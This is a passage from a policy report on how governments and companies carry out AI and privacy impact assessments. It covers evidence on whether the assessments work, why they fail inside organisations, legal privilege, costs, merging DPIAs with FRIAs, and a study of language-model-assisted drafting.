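In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied how the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers had responded to the law. He found that an agency's environmental specialists gained influence when outside groups could challenge a weak impact statement in court. The fair lending interviews describe something similar, with the pressure coming from examiners instead of lawsuits. The two findings come from different fields four decades apart, which makes both more credible. Taylor's case studies can't show how many projects improved, because nobody knows what the agencies would have built without the law. The threat of lawsuits has also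 weakened, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies when reviewing these statements.

Environmental impact statements also take a long time, four and a half years on average according to a 2020 calculation by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. An AI assessment takes far less time, but a full account of its value would have to count the hours that caseworkers and claimants spend on it.

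Attempts to measure harm directly are rarer, but there is one for restaurant hygiene grades. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards graded A, B or C for restaurants to display to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after the change. They found that grading had reduced admissions by about 20%. For years, supporters of disclosure laws cited this as proof that publishing a simple fact could protect people's health.

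In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question using more years of hospital data and a second set of records on reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been unusually high and were going to fall anyway. They also found an "effect" when they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Their study removes the best-known evidence that grades prevent illness, though it doesn't prove that grades are useless.

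An evaluation of AI assessments could easily make the same mistake, because governments often introduce a safeguard just after a scandal, when the problem is at its worst. Suppose a software fault wrongly stops 300 payments in 2027, and the city responds by requiring assessments from 2028. Wrongful stops would fall in 2028 even if nobody read the assessments, but the city would probably attribute the drop to them.

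### The last step

No known study compares harm to people with and without a required AI impact assessment. The New York studies count and check documents, the lending interviews describe conduct, and *Actionable Auditing* measures error rates after publicity that no law required. The Dutch trials of the FRAIA had no comparison group.

The EU's rules will make such a study possible, because in December 2027 the FRIA duty will begin to apply to public hospitals that introduce software to sort job applications, but not to private companies that do the same. Researchers could send invented applications, identical except for the applicant's name, to hospitals and companies that introduce such software in the year before that date and in the year after. If the gap between groups of applicants shrank at the hospitals and stayed the same at the companies, the duty would be a likely cause.

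The study could still find no difference even if the duty had worked. A supplier that improves its software because of the hospitals' questions will probably sell the better version to everyone, so the companies' applicants would benefit too. To detect this, researchers would have to record which version each employer used and send the first applications by early 2027.

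## Why assessments go wrong inside organisations

Researchers know more about how organisations assess privacy than about how they assess AI, because the EU has required DPIAs since 2018. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees had 4 to 29 years' experience and included data protection officers, consultants, lawyers and an auditor.

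Assessments had been a legal duty for almost seven years, but these 26 people had no common procedure. Fourteen used a method that they or their organisation had devised. The tool they mentioned most often was the French data protection authority's method and software, followed by Excel. Of the 22 who explained how they find risks, half relied on brainstorming, discussion or their own experience. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough. Eleven said they rarely or never involve the people whose data the organisation uses, and five said they do.

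Only five of the 26 interviewees had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Sixteen had not, and five didn't say. One who had used the Dutch FRAIA for it complained that "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for guidelines from European and national authorities. That complaint is now partly out of date, since the Dutch interior ministry has revised the FRAIA and the European Commission has published a draft template. But deployers still don't know what a regulator will accept. Another interviewee pointed out that deployers have to write the FRIA but may be unable to make a more powerful provider fix the risks they find.

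Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and relied on participants' accounts of their own work. Organisations that employ a privacy professional probably do better assessments than those that don't, so the study may understate the problems.

### How the failures show in the document

A reader can often recognise a failed assessment without knowing the organisation. In the benefits example, the signs might be these:

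| What went wrong | How it shows in the city's assessment |
|---|---|
| The city started after signing the contract | One sentence dismisses the random draw, and no measure requires anything of the supplier |
| Somebody copied an old assessment | Part of the text describes a parking permit model, and no figure comes from the benefits office |
| One junior employee wrote it | Every measure is something that employee could arrange, such as a training course or a new privacy notice |
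| Several forms cover the same system | The DPIA counts 10,000 affected people and the FRIA counts 1,000 |
| Nobody can delay the launch | The measures that matter most have dates after the launch |
| Nobody updates it | It describes version 2 while investigators use version 4, and its owner has left the city |

Several of the privacy professionals said that organisations start the assessment as an afterthought, when changes are harder to make. In *PRIVY*, a study of software for privacy assessments (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner described a team that ignored privacy until the end and then needed two more weeks of work with other engineers. To avoid this, one organisation reviews privacy risks in every sprint, the short work cycle of software teams. Another requires its procurement department to check suppliers' privacy controls beforehand. The procurement rule suits the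 city better, because the city buys its model ready-made.

Copying is tempting because suppliers provide ready-made text, but some of the professionals found suppliers' assessments incomplete, and one called them intentionally vague. The city can safely copy a supplier's description of encryption, but not a supplier's estimate of how many families will miss the rent. The city could require every assessment to include a few facts that are only available locally, such as last year's number of claims, the error rate on its own files and the name of the person who can restart a payment.

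One consultant's impression was that organisations leave data protection to a single person in 99% of cases, and others described the same thing. In one organisation without a data protection officer, the task went to whoever seemed to understand DPIAs. Some organisations now hold a kick-off meeting or draw up a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, but a chart doesn't give anyone time to do the work. A junior employee can reasonably collect the answers if someone senior reads the evidence and rates the risks.

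Organisations differ most on whether to delay a launch. Two of the professionals said they block a project if the risk is too high. Another said their organisation asks senior leadership to formally accept any high risks it can't reduce in time. One more said their organisation lets projects proceed while staff are still working on the measures, and temporarily accepts the remaining risk. Formal acceptance records which senior leader took responsibility for the risk, but a busy executive may sign without proper review if the request arrives the day before launch. The city could enforce a delay by telling its IT department not to connect the model to live claims until the alderman has signed.

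Failures to update an assessment are harder to notice. Six of the professionals said that organisations don't review finished assessments, and one described clients who consider the job done and forget about it. Those who named a review interval gave anything from three months to three years. Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a 2026 annex to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to parliament, calls it good practice to evaluate a DPIA every three years if the use of data hasn't changed. Three years may be soon enough for a stable database, but it is too long for a model that its supplier replaces twice a year, unless someone in the city is watching for new versions.

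### Small public bodies

A ministry can employ a lawyer, a statistician and an ethicist, while a small town may have one information officer who also runs the website. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has observed that smaller organisations lag because they lack capacity, which fits such towns, though it was describing organisations in general. The authority also warned in February 2026 that fast roll-outs and the wish for quick results left too little room for controls to develop. Organisations preparing for the AI Act were unsure how to classify their systems, how to divide responsibility internally and what to document. The authority had an interest in reporting these problems because it was asking the government to invest in supervisors, including itself, but the privacy professionals describe much the same shortages.

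Sharing the work between towns helps more than another handbook would. A town with twelve systems that each need a 60-hour assessment would have 720 hours of work, nearly half a year for one person. If ten towns used eight of the same systems, they could divide up the 40 hours per system that don't depend on the town, such as checking the supplier's security. Each town's total would fall to 432 hours. Each town would still have to do the other 20 hours per system itself, because they cover local differences such as whether payments stop during an investigation.

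One of the professionals carries out such "umbrella" DPIAs for many organisations at once. No particular customer is responsible for the use of the data at that stage, so the assessors can negotiate with a cloud provider about its faults without exposing any customer to a fine. SURF's work on Copilot for Dutch universities shows that a provider will at least partly change a product under this kind of pressure.

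Public bodies can also share statistical skills. In 2025 the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, the national statistics office and the employee insurance agency UWV built a test for algorithms that select people. It combines UWV's data with the statistics office's records of characteristics such as migration background, which UWV never sees. The test shows whether the algorithm selects some groups more often, and whether staff do the same when they select people by hand. According to Ministerie van BZK, CPB recommends opening the test to the whole of government, and the ministry is working out what that would take. The test could give a city that doesn't record its claimants' origins the error rates its assessment most needs.

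### Companies and the launch date

Large companies can more easily afford the specialists, but their assessments can conflict with plans to launch a product. One practitioner in the Privy study could raise privacy risks, but expected leadership to decide whether to "still push the feature out". Another predicted that if developers wrote the reports, none would reach leadership, because no developer would want to get into trouble for missing something. A company that wants honest reports therefore has to let them bypass the product manager, and must not punish people for their contents.

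*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI. It found that awareness has grown, the work has become more routine, and companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But staff still often lack training and support, and the tools often don't fit their product. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how regulators see such work. The evidence is mostly interviews, and the 161 papers include only two controlled experiments, so the review is better at describing obstacles than at showing which remedies work.

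Microsoft published its impact assessment template in June 2022. A team describes the system and its intended uses, lists who each use could benefit or harm, and considers what would happen if the system failed or was misused. The team also checks whether any use is "sensitive", meaning that it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Sensitive uses go to a separate review. The company's internal standard requires teams to complete the template early in development, have reviewers approve it, and update it at least once a year and before each new release stage. These are sensible safeguards against late starts and forgotten updates, but outsiders can't easily check whether teams follow them because Microsoft doesn't normally publish completed assessments.

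A company without a template can buy ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a 39-page standard that sells for 181 Swiss francs. It has clauses on timing, responsibilities, thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, approval and review, and an example template in an annex. Some headings closely resemble Microsoft's, such as those on geographical areas and languages and on the complexity of the deployment environment. The standard gives guidance, so a company's claim to follow it does not mean the company has passed an inspection. How well the approval clause works also depends on whom the company appoints as approver. A buyer should ask a supplier for that person's name and for an example of a launch he or she delayed.

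### The fear of writing a risk down

Suppose a company writes in an assessment that its hiring filter will probably discard more qualified women than men. If the company then launches the filter and applicants sue, their lawyer will want the assessment as evidence that the company knew of the risk. Some companies therefore have a lawyer commission the assessment, hoping that legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, will cover it.

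Legal privilege offers less protection in the United States than it seems to. It covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so applicants who sue can still demand the error rates. A related protection, for documents prepared for a lawsuit, usually doesn't apply if the company would have produced the document anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the consultant had worked for the bank's law firm, because the bank would have needed a similar report for its business. A company required by law to carry out an impact assessment would have the same difficulty.

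A company that writes nothing also takes a risk, because it may be breaking a law that requires an assessment and will struggle to show that it looked for a fairer alternative. The most damaging document is probably one that records a serious risk and no response. So the company should record what it did about each risk and why, beside the risk itself, and put the lawyer's opinion on liability in a separate memo.

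Legislators can reduce the legal fear that discourages candour in assessments. Under Virginia's privacy law, the attorney general can demand a company's assessment, but the public can't inspect it, and handing it over doesn't waive privilege. American lending law protects the results of certain voluntary self-tests, provided the lender corrects what it finds. That condition is worth copying, because without it a company could use the protection to hide a fault and leave it in place. Both rules also prevent rejected applicants from reading the document. No known study measures how often legal fear changes what people write, so it is hard to judge whether the extra candour would justify the secrecy.

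### Hours and money

Few figures have been published on the money and time that assessments take, and most come from someone with a stake in them. When the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in 2012, it estimated that a DPIA would cost about €14,000 for a small project, €34,500 for a medium one and €149,000 for a large one. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had no reason to exaggerate the cost, and prices have risen since. The estimate of half a day to a day for updating a Copilot DPIA also comes from an interested party, a consultant.

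*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed software projects about the AI Act as a whole, without isolating impact assessments. Respondents still spent little time checking legal requirements, but some expected that time to grow by 20 to 49%, or even 50%. The survey also gauged demand for AI agents that would do this checking, and such agents look more attractive if the workload is about to rise.

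Organisational or cultural problems may be a bigger obstacle to data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) than time. Of the 26 privacy professionals, 23 described these problems, including managers who don't see the value of a DPIA, while only five complained that DPIAs take a long time. The two complaints overlap, however, because limited resources were among the organisational or cultural problems.

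For the city, the work takes roughly 180 hours if six people spend five hours each in meetings and another 150 hours between them gathering facts, testing and writing. At €60 an hour, that costs €10,800, plus the fees for the claimants' panel. Without those fees, the cost is €15 for each of the 720 people whom the retrained model wrongly flags in its first year.

### One assessment for several laws

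Most systems that need a FRIA also need a DPIA. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) compares the AI Act's list of 25 high-risk uses with data protection law and finds that 22 require a DPIA and the other three may, depending on the circumstances. Security rules and sector laws can add further forms, and one of the privacy professionals spoke of "assessment fatigue".

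The two assessments overlap mainly in their facts. Both need the system's purpose, the people affected, the data, the duration and the safeguards. The city can keep these in one file with one owner, then write a separate chapter for the judgements each law requires. The FRIA could reuse this much:

| Subject | What the DPIA supplies | What the FRIA has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Where the data come from and who receives them | What an investigator does with a claim, and when payment can stop |
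| People | Claimants whose data the model reads | Their children, and families who stop claiming out of fear |
| Risks | Leaks, wrong data, use of data for a new purpose | Missed rent, unequal selection, no effective way to appeal |
| Oversight | Who may see the ranking | Who may overrule it, and how often they do |
| Complaints | How to correct a wrong address | How to restore a wrongly stopped payment |

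If collecting shared facts takes half of the 180 hours, the city saves about 90 hours by collecting them only once. It also avoids publishing two different figures for the same thing. The Ministerie van BZK is developing an online form for the FRAIA, which it plans to join where possible with its DPIA form and the EU's FRIA template, so that public bodies don't do the work twice.

Of the 23 privacy professionals asked about a single assessment for privacy, security, human rights and other matters, eight described benefits and thirteen described difficulties. One thought that extending the DPIA to cover the FRIA would save money and time, but warned against treating the two as identical. Another imagined the combined document running to a hundred pages. A third thought that including a DPIA in a general business analysis would reduce it to one or two performance figures. Few people can judge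 security, privacy and human rights equally well, so a combined form can also hide that nobody competent answered one of its parts.

Allowing a FRIA to cross-reference a DPIA creates a similar danger. The FRIA might answer the question about risks to claimants with "see DPIA, section 6", where section 6 explains that only authorised staff can open the files. That answer can be true without anybody having had to think about payments being stopped.

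A good DPIA should already contain the answer, because the law largely expects it to cover risks to all of people's rights and freedoms. But the professionals complained that many DPIAs deal with risks to the organisation instead of risks to people, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that deployers overlooked most rights other than privacy and equal treatment. It is safer for the FRIA to refer to the DPIA only for facts and to judge each right afresh. The reference should also give the DPIA's version number, or someone may later change the DPIA and alter the FRIA without noticing.

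### When software writes the draft

Software could help with nearly all these failures, since it doesn't depend on staff having spare time and can be used to start an assessment on the first day of a project. Pandit and Rintamäki note that the automated tool planned under the AI Act could be anything from a checklist for working out who needs a FRIA to a program that helps carry one out. The privacy professionals had doubts about the products they knew. One complained that OneTrust, a commercial compliance program, can produce high, medium and low ratings based on opinion instead of evidence. The same person said it is expensive because hardly anyone can use it well without consultants.

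Lee and colleagues tested whether a language model improves the result. They built two versions of a tool called Privy, which guides users from a product idea to its possible uses, then to privacy risks and measures against them. One version is a plain template in Google Docs. The other uses GPT-4.1 to suggest uses and write an example of each of twelve kinds of risk. For the measures, it offers only questions. Users must rate each suggested risk before including it, a step added to discourage them from copying suggestions without thinking.

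Twenty-four practitioners who build AI products but aren't privacy experts took part, and the researchers assigned them at random, twelve to each version. Each participant assessed one of two invented products, a meeting assistant that writes summaries or a social media feature for choosing who sees a post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan measures. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

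| Experts' view of the report | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risks could do serious harm | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The measures address the risks | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The measures are specific to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The measures are practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The average rating for the measures was between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" with the template, and between "slightly agree" and "agree" with the model. That is an improvement, but it still leaves work for an expert. Participants rated the two versions about equally useful and easy to use, so an organisation can't rely on staff satisfaction to judge which tool produces better assessments.

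The experiment shows that people write better reports with the model, but it doesn't show that they think better. Some participants accepted the model's text unchanged, and Lee and colleagues didn't test reports written by the model alone, so we can't tell how much the participants added. One participant feared that less experienced colleagues would approve whatever the model suggested. Others guarded against its influence by writing down their own ideas first, and one proposed that the tool withhold its prompts until the user had done so. A follow-up study could include a false risk among the suggestions, leave out an obvious real one, and count how many people notice.

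The setting was also easier than real work. The researchers supplied the product descriptions, so participants didn't have to get facts from a supplier, and no product launch depended on the results. Each report covered only three risks, so the ratings don't show what the participants missed. Lee and colleagues call for studies of how such tools affect real product decisions. Models newer than GPT-4.1 would probably write better drafts, but a tired reader has even less reason to question a more convincing draft.

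The model is most useful to the city for suggesting harms after the team and the claimants' panel have listed their own. It might well identify the problem with past addresses. But it has no information about the three-week queue for opened files unless somebody supplies it, and it may write a plausible sentence saying that files are reviewed promptly. The city should mark the text that software drafted, require a named source for every local fact, and leave the ratings and the decision to people who will have to defend them before the council.
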